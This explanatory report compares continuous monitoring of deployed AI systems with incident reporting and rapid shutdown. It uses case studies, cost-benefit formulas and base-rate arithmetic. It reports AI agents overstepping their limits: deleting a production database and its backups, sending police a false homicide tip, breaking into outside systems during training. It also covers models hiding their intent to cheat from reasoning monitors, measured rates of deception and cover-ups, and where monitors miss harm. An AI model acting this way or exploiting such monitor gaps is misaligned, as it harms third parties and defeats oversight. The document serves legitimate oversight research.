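# Monitoring Deployed AI Systems Versus Relying on Incident Reports and Rapid Shutdown

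## What are the two ways of finding harm from an AI system in use?

AI systems sometimes cause harm that nobody foresaw during testing. One way to find it is continuous monitoring, in which software routinely checks the system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions, whether or not anyone has complained. The other is to wait for an incident report and then quickly stop or limit the system. An incident report is an account of a harmful or dangerous event that a user, victim, employee, company or outsider sends to someone who can act on it. The choice matters more now that companies have released AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, often for hours without a person approving each step. Checking all of that activity costs money and produces false alarms, whereas waiting for reports costs little until something goes badly wrong.

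### One fault, followed both ways

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, broke its coding agent, Claude Code, in spring 2026 and took about two weeks to fix it. On 26 March the company shipped a change meant to save money by clearing the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the software cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found it forgetful and repetitive, which is a mild harm.

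Anthropic learned of the bug from users, who complained through a feedback command and in public posts. Their complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback, and another change, live since 4 March, was making the product worse in a different way. Staff could not reproduce the bug at first because an internal experiment and a display change masked it. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week, and the fix went out on 10 April, fifteen days after the bug was introduced. In August 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first complaints about three infrastructure bugs had also looked like normal variation.

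The bug had gone undetected through code review, several kinds of automated test and use by staff, but it had a measurable side effect that a monitor on live traffic could have detected. Affected requests could no longer use the cache, a stored copy of earlier input that reduces the computation needed for repeat requests. Anthropic thinks this is why some users hit their usage limits early. An alarm on cache misses in resumed sessions might have gone off within a day or so, but only if somebody had thought to track them and the change had stood out from everyday noise.

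Some faults cause harm before anyone can report them. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor, running on a Claude model, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the founder's account that a single call to the hosting provider wiped the data and its backups with no confirmation step. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The founder's post about it the next day may have helped other customers, but only a check before the command ran could have saved the database.

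### What counts as a deployed system

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, starts the post-deployment period when a system enters "at least partial working operation". A deployed system is therefore an AI system in real use, whether by customers or inside the company that built it. Internal use counts because employees often have newer models than the public does and give them wide access to code, messages and infrastructure, while far fewer people can notice a problem.

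Training and evaluation are separate from use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, where the company trains and tests models in closed environments, from internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work, and from external deployment. Research can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that the public never had access to the versions involved.

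Incidents like this count as evidence about deployed systems because they also test whether a monitor flags the event, who hears about it, and how fast those people act. US federal guidance from October 2026 is similarly broad. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the guidance defines a "control incident" by an agent's significant uninstructed actions against its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the developer is harmed. The guidance has a separate category for near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

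It is less clear how far this evidence applies to other settings. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that internal usage reflects the workflows of the company's own researchers and may not predict behaviour elsewhere. A company can also pause its own training run without cutting off paying customers, so stopping times from research are probably shorter than those a public product would achieve.

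### Kinds of monitor

Monitors differ in when they act and in what they can read.

A blocking monitor checks an action before it happens. Claude Code has one called auto mode, which has been on by default for many customers since August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles tool calls, which are the agent's instructions to other software, such as shell commands. Routine calls, such as reading a file, go straight through. Riskier ones go to a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. The classifier first makes a quick decision, tuned to err towards blocking, and reasons through the case at length only if that decision is to block. This is staged monitoring, in which checks that need more compute run only on what a lighter first check flags.

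The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose so that a persuasive excuse cannot affect the verdict, and strips out tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. This leaves the classifier with less context. If an agent cancels a job the user never named, for example, the classifier's input does not show whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it.

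A person clicking "approve" is also a blocking monitor, though apparently a poor one. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode caught 89% of the same ones. The testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake, so their result may somewhat understate how well people do in real use, but the gap is very large.

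Other monitors review transcripts minutes or even weeks after the event. They cannot undo what has happened, but they can take longer and read more. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's system begins with probes on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. When the probes flag something, an AI reviewer reads the recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. If that looks suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the whole sequence of events. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of what the probes passed as harmless, to catch what they missed. Its most advanced training runs and internal coding traffic go straight to the reviewer.

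OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) used one model to read another's written reasoning and found that models planning to cheat on a task often stated this outright. Penalising such thoughts during training tended to make models hide them, so OpenAI advised against it. A reasoning monitor and an action blocker can each catch harm that the other misses, because a model may take a harmful action without writing down any bad intention, or write down a bad intention while its actions still look innocent.

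Researchers at OpenAI have also had models read real conversations and look in the user's replies for signs that the help had failed, including cases where the user had not noticed. This falls somewhere between the two ways of finding harm, since it uses the user's reaction in place of a formal complaint.

The last kind of monitor tracks overall statistics without needing to read any conversations. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Microsoft that raises an alarm when more than 4% of a service's calls have failed over the past 60 minutes. Monitors like this are good at catching a fault that affects many users a little, but they would miss a single deleted database because it would not noticeably change the average.

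Even with such monitors running, people reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, against 13.7% in its other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher share partly to immature products and to monitors adapted from other kinds of service. People caught problems that the automated checks had missed, and it was often users who noticed bad answers. However, the data stop in February 2024, and most of the serious incidents were slow or failed service, so the figure is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour by today's agents.

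Part of that gap may be permanent. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue that some harms, especially those spread thinly over many people, never appear in the provider's data. These harms are found only when the people affected tell someone, such as the company, the police or a newspaper.

### From the event to the stop

Finding harm is only useful if someone acts on it. Rapid intervention means stopping or limiting a system soon after a problem is known, by shutting it down, rolling it back to an earlier version, blocking access or removing a feature. Operators can do this before they know the cause. Chen and colleagues traced 21.5% of serious incidents at Microsoft to bugs in code, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code. Engineers on call often preferred a quicker fix, such as a rollback.

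The delay before the stop has three parts:

- **Event to detection:** the time until a monitor flags the event or a person notices it.
- **Detection to notification:** the time until someone able to act hears of it.
- **Notification to stop:** the time that person needs to judge the alert, decide and carry out the intervention.

The first two together make up the detection lag, which is the time from the start of a harmful event until someone who can act knows about it.

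Two incidents from 2026, neither of them in customer use, show how widely these times vary. On 18 July, a Claude model working through an evaluation sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police learned of it in early October, as the tip had gone into their spam. In this case, the people to notify included those who might act on the false information as well as those who could stop the model.

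In September a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet when it should not have. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a "Control Room" that can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order.

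Those 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to decide. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's targets from August are an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, then a pause unless staff can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A one-hour response would be excellent for a fault like the Claude Code bug but useless for PocketOS. Monitoring mostly shortens the time to detection and doesn't by itself speed up a slow decision. A monitor that blocks actions avoids the delay altogether, provided it recognises the action as harmful.

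### Counting hits and mistakes

Four numbers describe how well a monitor does. Anthropic's early tests of auto mode supply two of them. The classifier let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. Suppose those rates held for 100,200 actions, of which 200 were harmful (an invented figure):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
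|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 166 | 34 | 200 |
| Harmless | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |
| Total | 566 | 99,634 | 100,200 |

The base rate is the share of all interactions in which the harmful event occurs, here 200 of 100,200, or about 0.2%. Recall is the share of harmful events that the monitor flags, here 166 of 200, or 83%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless interactions that it flags, here 400 of 100,000, or 0.4%. Precision is the share of flagged interactions that are harmful, here 166 of 566, or 29%. So even if a monitor flags only one in 250 harmless interactions, most of its alarms can still be false.

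Recall trades off against the false positive rate. Auto mode's quick first check, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding the slower second check removed nearly all of those false alarms, but more dangerous actions were missed.

Recall is also the hardest of the four to estimate. With about nine misses in 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Those 52 cases were in the test set because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test set could not include harmful actions that nobody noticed, so a monitor's measured recall covers only harm that people found some other way.

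### How much monitoring to add

Any widely used public system will attract some reports whatever its maker decides, so the main decision is how much monitoring to add. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers. Six explicitly describe a channel for reports, six explicitly describe monitoring of outputs, and five describe both, though actual practice may go further than what companies publish. The benefit of adding monitoring is the harm it prevents beyond what reports and a quick stop would have prevented anyway. A simple formula can compare that benefit with the cost of monitoring. The benefit would have been avoiding some part of fifteen days of worse coding help in the case of the Claude Code bug, and the loss of the whole database in the case of PocketOS.

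Reports are a weaker fallback for systems that only a company's own staff use, or that are still in training. Few outsiders can notice anything, and those who do, like the Philadelphia police, may not know that an AI system was involved.

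## How can the costs and benefits be compared?

The main argument for relying on incident reports is that monitoring costs money on every interaction, including the great majority in which nothing goes wrong.

### The two positions

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make this case in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested. They recommend adverse event reporting, in which a government agency collects incident reports. Companies would incur reporting costs only when an adverse event occurred, and the agency could ask for less paperwork about minor events. The agency would also save money by waiting for reports instead of watching companies continuously.

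Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, note that a government needs staff and equipment up front for licensing, audits and active monitoring, and that the US AI Safety Institute had only $10 million for 2024. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by three of the same researchers, argues that a government can start a reporting system small and expand it later, without massive new spending.

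Reporting is not always cheap, though. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be far larger. They also concede that people often fail to make reports the law requires, such as reports of vaccine reactions, and that companies can report an event accurately only if they are equipped to monitor for it. This weakens the argument that reporting is cheaper than monitoring, because if a company needs a monitor to notice an event, the cost of reporting includes the monitor. A company that relies on users to notice problems saves that money, but the harm continues until a user complains.

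Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to go well beyond collecting incident reports and link data on which products contain AI models, how people use those products and what harm follows. Usage data might show, for example, that many employers screen CVs with the same few systems, so that one biased system could hurt applicants at many companies. A rejected applicant would struggle to report this, because the pattern isn't visible from a single rejection. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that users expect privacy and that somebody has to pay for the monitoring. They warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality unless companies have a reason to do it well.

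These positions overlap considerably. Stein and colleagues' first recommendation is to prioritise incident monitoring and reporting. Bommasani and colleagues say reporting complements other ways of assessing risk after release, such as large-scale studies, but cannot replace them. Both groups mainly address what governments should collect, whereas a company deciding whether to run a classifier over its own traffic faces different costs.

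### A formula for the value of a monitor

A monitor can reduce harm by finding it sooner or by blocking it altogether. Its yearly benefit is therefore:

*incidents per year × recall × harm per day × days of detection lag saved, plus the harm prevented outright by blocking*

Its yearly cost is:

*interactions per year × (cost of checking one interaction + flag rate × cost of reviewing one flag)*

The flag rate is the share of all interactions that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly. Adding the monitor is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds the cost.

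An incident here means a whole episode, such as the fifteen days of the Claude Code bug, and recall means the share of episodes that the monitor detects. Recall on episodes can be much higher than recall on single interactions. Suppose a monitor catches one bad interaction in ten. If a fault produces twelve bad interactions and the monitor's misses are independent, the chance that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. The misses may not be independent, however, since a monitor that misses a kind of harm once will probably miss it again.

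Monitoring saves the days between when the monitor would detect a problem and when reports alone would reveal it. The time needed to decide on a shutdown and carry it out is the same in both cases if staff act on an alert as quickly as on a complaint, but they may be slower if most alerts are false.

Some harm, like the PocketOS deletion, is over before anyone could respond, so the benefit of blocking needs its own term. That term is the number of such events per year, times the share the monitor blocks, times the loss from each.

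### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A company's AI system handles one billion interactions a year. It occasionally develops a fault that does $200,000 of harm a day until someone stops it. Users' reports reach the right person after 40 days. A monitor would detect 70% of these faults after one day.

The monitor then saves an average of 0.7 × $200,000 × 39 days, or $5.46 million, per incident. Checking costs $0.002 per interaction, or $2 million a year. The monitor flags 0.1% of interactions, or a million a year, and reviewing them at $5 each costs another $5 million. The total is $7 million a year, so the monitor pays for itself if there are at least 1.3 incidents a year.

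If reports arrived after 5 days instead of 40, the monitor would save only 4 days, worth $560,000 per incident, and the company would need 12.5 incidents a year to break even. The same monitor would lose nine-tenths of its value because reports arrived sooner, so a company with a well-staffed complaints channel has less reason to buy a monitor than one that ignores its users.

Some of the other assumptions matter just as much, and some hardly matter at all:

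| Assumption changed | Saving per incident | Yearly cost | Incidents per year to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.46 million | $7 million | 1.3 |
| Reports arrive after 5 days | $560,000 | $7 million | 12.5 |
| Monitor flags 0.05% of interactions | $5.46 million | $4.5 million | 0.8 |
| Monitor checks a random 10% of interactions | $5.46 million | $700,000 | 0.13 |
| Harm starts at $10,000 a day and grows by $10,000 daily | $5.73 million | $7 million | 1.2 |
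| Harm grows in this way and reports arrive after 5 days | $98,000 | $7 million | 71 |

Most of the cost in the example comes from people reviewing flags, so halving the flag rate would save more than making the checks free. The number of flags that turn out to be real depends on the base rate, which is the subject of the next section.

The row on sampling assumes that a fault lasting 40 days affects many interactions. A monitor that checks one in ten of them would probably notice the fault on the first day, at a tenth of the cost, and would pay for itself if one such incident occurred about every eight years. Sampling does not help when a single command can do the damage, because a monitor that checks 10% of commands will see only 10% of the destructive ones, so the benefit falls as fast as the cost. Checking everything is therefore easier to justify for an agent that can delete a database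 than for a chatbot whose faults make thousands of answers slightly worse.

When harm grows over time, a slow report allows far more harm than a fast one. Under this assumption, the monitor breaks even at about the same number of incidents as before if reports take 40 days. If they take 5 days, the monitor is almost worthless because the harm is still small when the first complaint arrives.

Faster detection also has diminishing returns. Sidhu and colleagues propose guidelines under which companies would design their monitoring to minimise the average time to detection. In the example, cutting the lag from 40 days to one is worth $5.46 million per incident, but going from a day to an hour adds only about $134,000. A company would be right to pay for the second reduction if the harm came quickly. If each incident caused $500,000 of damage within seconds, a monitor that blocked 70% of incidents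 would save an average of $350,000 per incident, and twenty incidents a year would cover its cost, however quickly they were reported.

### Published estimates

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no cost-benefit study of monitoring deployed AI systems, though one may exist elsewhere. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) states that no validated methods exist for monitoring AI after deployment, which would make such a study hard to do well. Without an agreed way to measure recall, for instance, nobody can estimate the benefits in the formula with much confidence.

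The nearest work, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), applies a result from the economics of information security. In 2002, the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under fairly broad assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on protecting against that loss, and often much less. This is because early spending removes the easy risks and each further dollar removes less. For AI agents, the rule would cap the whole budget for controls, including human review and automatic cut-offs, at roughly a third of the harm the company expects its agents to cause.

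The 37% rule is a stricter test than breaking even. In the worked example, an incident with no monitor costs $8 million, so 1.3 incidents a year give an expected loss of about $10 million. A $7 million monitor would cost more than two-thirds of that. Under the rule, spending that much would be justified only at about 2.4 incidents a year or more. Breaking even shows only that the monitor is better than nothing, and a company with 1.3 incidents a year might do better still with a cheaper one, such as the 10% sample. However, the rule depends on protection improving smoothly as spending rises, and some monitors may do nothing useful at half the price.

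*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a company that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defence. Wider deployment lets a breach spread further. If the possible loss is severe enough relative to the company's preparedness, its best choice is not to deploy at all. The formula above takes the number of interactions as fixed, so it leaves out this option. Taking away an agent's permission to delete backups may be cheaper than monitoring how it uses that permission.

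### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is probably extreme harm. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance each year of a $10 billion disaster, and the monitor would prevent it 70% of the time. The expected saving is $7 million a year, enough to pay for the monitor even if nothing else went wrong. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the saving is $700,000 and hardly affects the decision. No company has the data to tell these two cases apart. People who disagree about the value of monitoring may disagree only about this probability, and a longer record of ordinary incidents would do little to resolve that disagreement.

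The formula also handles irreversible harm poorly. It counts every lost dollar equally, whenever it is lost, so many small losses can add up to the equivalent of one large one. This is reasonable for bad coding help, which users can fix, but not for deaths or a loss that would bankrupt a customer. Someone especially concerned with avoiding such outcomes would pay much more for a blocking monitor than it was expected to save.

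Monitoring also produces knowledge, which the formula leaves out. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that no one can judge the size of a risk from reports without also knowing how often people use the system. Fifty complaints might mean that a product is dangerous or only that many people use it. Monitoring a random sample of traffic supplies the missing total. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further and argues that a company cannot work out what its controls are worth if it cannot reconstruct what its agents did. This is somewhat circular, because the company needs records to decide whether keeping them is worth the money. A sensible approach is to monitor a small sample for a few months, estimate the incident rate and then decide whether to monitor the rest, although a few months of data will reveal little about events that happen once a decade.

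Monitoring may also deter misuse, since users who know that a company checks for it may not attempt it. Counts of caught incidents do not include this benefit. However, Stein and colleagues note that if governments require companies to publish figures on misuse, companies may have an incentive to detect less of it.

Some drawbacks of monitoring are also missing from the comparison. When a blocking monitor stops harmless work, the user loses time. A million mistaken blocks a year would waste about 17,000 hours even if each one took only a minute. Loss of privacy is harder to put a dollar value on, but it matters to people who would prefer that nobody checked their conversations.

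### When the harm falls on someone else

In the example so far, all harm counts equally, whoever suffers it. But a company choosing a monitor will mainly count the harm it expects to pay for. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) examines the effects of this incentive on accidents in general. It compares liability, where victims can sue after harm, with regulation, where the law sets a standard of care in advance.

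In the model, a company spends an amount *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. If an accident would cause harm *h*, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

*x + p(x) × h*

Under liability alone, the company instead minimises

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

where *q* is the chance that the victims sue, *y* is the value of the company's assets, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The company will spend too little on care if victims might not sue or if the harm exceeds what it could pay.

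Monitoring is a form of care, so the same reasoning applies. Suppose the company in the worked example expects to pay for only 20% of the harm. Each incident the monitor shortens would then save the company $1.09 million instead of $5.46 million, so the company would need 6.4 incidents a year to break even. At three incidents a year, the monitor would prevent far more harm than it costs, but the company would lose money by buying it.

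Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers underinvest in safety, partly because they are racing their competitors and partly because they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. This argument from incentives does not show how much they underinvest in monitoring. Companies also lose money without being sued, for example when customers leave. The Claude Code bug hurt paying users, which gave Anthropic a strong commercial reason to find it. The Philadelphia police who received a false homicide tip were not customers, and shortening that incident would have earned the company very little.

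One remedy is to require monitoring by law, but the regulator in Shavell's analysis cannot see how much harm each company might do, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Low-risk companies must then spend too much on safety, while high-risk companies may spend too little. For example, a rule that every provider must check every interaction would require too much monitoring of a recipe chatbot and might require too little of an agent with access to hospital records. Sidhu and colleagues propose more frequent and detailed monitoring for systems with higher risk ratings, which would help if the ratings are roughly right.

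Shavell finds that combining a legal minimum standard with the threat of lawsuits is usually best. The minimum can be modest, lower than it would need to be if nobody could sue, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies to do more. The exception is when victims sue so rarely, or companies can pay so little, that the threat changes nobody's behaviour. In that case, safety depends on the legal standard alone.

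Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, gives the best theoretical argument for waiting until harm occurs. He imagines restaurants that can install sprinklers for $2,000 each. Sprinklers cut the chance of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire does $100,000 of harm. Checking every restaurant for sprinklers costs $500 per restaurant. If a court checks only after a fire, the average cost falls to $5, because only 1% of restaurants with sprinklers have fires. Restaurants still install sprinklers because they would otherwise face a 4% chance of paying $100,000. Random inspections cost less than inspecting every restaurant, but more than waiting for a fire. With a $100,000 fine, the state would have to inspect at least 2% of restaurants to make sprinklers worth buying, at an average cost of $10.

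The result supports the intuition that inspecting only after something has gone wrong costs little. It applies only partly to AI monitoring, because the inspector in the example checks for a precaution and cannot put out a fire. A monitor on an AI system can find harm that is already under way and help to end it, a benefit that Shavell's comparison leaves out. The result also depends on the restaurant being able to pay. If it had only $10,000, its expected liability without sprinklers would be 4% of that, or $400, and it would not spend $2,000 to avoid it.

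According to Shavell's 1983 paper, victims may fail to sue when they cannot trace the harm to its source or when it is spread over many people. People are unlikely to report such harms for much the same reasons. For example, each applicant rejected by a biased hiring system sees one rejection and has little evidence of the cause. Because reports and lawsuits would both tend to fail there, this is one of the stronger cases for requiring some monitoring by law. Monitoring only one provider's traffic might also miss the problem, so the requirement would probably have to include the wider data on use and outcomes that Stein and colleagues want governments to collect.

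## What do low base rates do to a monitor?

Most of the cost in the worked example came from people reviewing flags. When harm is rare, nearly all of those flags are false, even if the monitor seldom makes a mistake.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose an AI system handles 10 million interactions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful interactions, along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

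The general formula follows from Bayes' rule, which shows how to update a probability on new evidence. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

*precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))*

The numerator is the share of all interactions that are harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and flagged. With the figures above, precision is 0.09%.

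The same rule is easier to use with odds:

*odds that a flag is real = odds of harm before the check × r / f*

Here *r / f* is 900, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 900. That is strong evidence, but the odds started at one to a million, so harm is still unlikely at 900 to a million.

People often overlook this because they consider how accurate a test is but forget how rare the thing it tests for is. This mistake is the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the idea to software that looks for break-ins on computer systems. Axelsson found that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is what limits such software, contrary to what people in the field had thought. In the later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson warned that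 the required false alarm rate might sometimes be too low to achieve.

In the example, perfect recall would find one more harmful interaction a day and raise precision only from 0.09% to 0.10%, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise precision to 0.9%. For half of its flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 1.1 million harmless interactions. In Anthropic's early tests, auto mode wrongly blocked one in 250.

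Raising the base rate among the interactions a monitor checks works as well as lowering its false positive rate, and may be easier. Suppose 5 of the 10 harmful interactions fall within the 1% of traffic in which an agent can delete data. A monitor that checked only this traffic would raise 4.5 correct flags and 100 false ones a day, for a precision of 4.3%, but it would miss the other five harmful interactions. Auto mode makes a similar tradeoff by letting routine actions through unchecked.

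### Adding a second check

Staged monitoring reduces false alarms by running a second check on only what the first one flagged. If the second check has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, it keeps 8.1 of the 9 real events and about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms, so precision rises from 0.09% to about 7.5%. A third check with the same rates would leave 7.3 real events and one false alarm. Each added check also misses some real events, so overall recall falls from 90% to 81% and then to 73%.

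This arithmetic assumes that the checks make different mistakes. The first monitor's false alarms are the harmless interactions that look most harmful, such as a nurse asking about lethal doses or an engineer deleting a test database on purpose. A second check may flag them for the same reasons. If it flagged 20% of them instead of 1%, 2,000 false alarms a day would remain and precision would be 0.4%. If it made the same mistakes as the first, it would remove none of them. Two checks are more likely to share mistakes if they run on the same model or read the same text, so it probably helps to give the second one different information, such as system logs.

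In April 2026, Anthropic published figures for the staged system that reviews its staff's use of its models. One monitor, which reads only the model's output, including its reasoning, flagged 1.2% of the traffic it checked. Another, which also reads what came before the output, flagged 1%. Both ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, so their mistakes may overlap.

A second stage discards 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads more, which would still leave about 500 flags for every million items checked. Software therefore summarises the remaining flags and sends a researcher the most worrying cases, about 30 summaries a week. Because the researcher's reading time is fixed, the system's usefulness depends on whether real problems rank near the top.

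To test this, Anthropic planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and four of them reached the top. With so few cases, this result is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The second stage also missed two real incidents that the first stage had flagged, in which the model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on more catastrophic risks. The company regularly changes these filters without measuring the effect on recall, so nobody knows how many other correct flags they discard.

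Screening in stages can also make a very large search feasible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of 481 million transcripts in which a first stage passed 9.2 million to a model for review. The whole search found four incidents.

Another response is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. In the example, a second independent flag on the same account would multiply the odds by another 900 and bring the chance of real harm to about 45%. But repeated flags are often not independent, since a security researcher whose legitimate work looks suspicious will trigger the monitor repeatedly. Waiting also doesn't help in cases like the PocketOS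 deletion.

### Checking a sample

Checking a random sample cuts false alarms and correct flags in the same proportion, so precision stays the same. With a 5% sample, the monitor in the example would raise about 500 false alarms a day and about one correct flag every two days. As in the worked example, sampling suits recurring faults far better than isolated events.

A 5% sample can catch an isolated event at most 5% of the time, and only 3.5% of the time if the monitor's recall is 70%. For a recurring fault, the average wait is

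*days until the first correct flag = 1 / (occurrences per day × share sampled × recall)*

A fault that recurs 100 times a day puts five cases in the sample, and the monitor flags 3.5 of them on average. The first flag arrives after about 0.3 days, or seven hours. The table uses the same 70% recall throughout:

| How often the harm occurs | Checking 5% | Checking everything |
|---|---|---|
| Once only | 3.5% chance of a flag | 70% chance of a flag |
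| Once a week | 200 days | 10 days |
| Once a day | 29 days | 1.4 days |
| 100 times a day | 7 hours | 21 minutes |
| 10,000 times a day | 4 minutes | 12 seconds |

Checking everything gains little for common faults, because staff would take longer than a few minutes to respond anyway. The gain is large for harm that occurs weekly or less often.

These times cover only the wait for the first correct flag, which someone still has to recognise among hundreds of false ones. Recurring faults are easier to recognise because their flags tend to resemble one another, so software that groups similar flags could reveal the pattern. The times also depend on the assumption that the monitor's misses are independent, which they may not be.

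Companies can sample more heavily where the danger is greater. Anthropic's output-only monitor checked all traffic from the most common agent tools but only 5% of other traffic that showed signs of tool use. The monitor that reads more than outputs covered 25% of the actions in those tools and a random 0.02% of all traffic. At 0.02%, it would take about 71 days to correctly flag, for the first time, a fault that recurred 100 times a day.

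With a 25% sampling rate, the monitor reads more than 25% of actions, because it reads the earlier part of a session along with the sampled action. If ten more actions follow a harmful one, there is a 94% chance that at least one of those ten is sampled, in which case the monitor also reads the harmful one.

### What zero findings prove

A monitor that finds nothing still provides some evidence that harm is rare. If the harmful event has probability *p* in each case, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So after *n* cases with no events, the rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three.

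Showing that a rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million clean cases. A person reading one case a minute would need about 28 working years to check them, so a monitor has to do nearly all of the checking. A monitor with a recall of 70% misses 30% of harmful cases, which raises the number of clean cases needed to about 4.3 million. If nobody knows the monitor's recall for that kind of harm, the rule gives no bound at all. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% would also raise about 3,000 false alarms over 3 million cases, and reviewers would have to clear every one correctly.

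Tests before release are much smaller than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions per model. If a behaviour never appeared in them, the rule of three would put its rate below about one in 1,400 sessions. Anthropic designed these sessions to provoke bad behaviour, so that bound would not apply directly to ordinary use. Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of test sessions could characterise the rarest behaviours well and calls this an inherent limitation of such tests.

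Anthropic spent 24 hours testing an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for dangerous behaviour before letting employees use it as an agent. The test missed the most concerning behaviours, which were found only through monitored use inside the company. One reason was that many of the worst behaviours are rare, so finding them takes a large number of transcripts. The test also involved only a small group of people and did not push the model hard enough on very long tasks. Real use provided enough transcripts and more varied conditions, which is a good argument for monitoring after release as well as testing before it.

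Clean cases also have to resemble the cases where the failure could occur. Three million short chats would not have revealed the Claude Code bug, which appeared only in sessions resumed after a break. A new version of a model may behave differently, so a count from the old version is only weak evidence about the new one.

### Measured rates

Companies have begun to publish rates for some kinds of harmful or worrying behaviour. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its figures for the model come mostly from automated monitoring of internal use. The monitors found the model trying to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses), and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%, or two in a million, and only in earlier versions of the model. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* gives a rate for clear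 cover-ups of below one in a million Claude Code transcripts.

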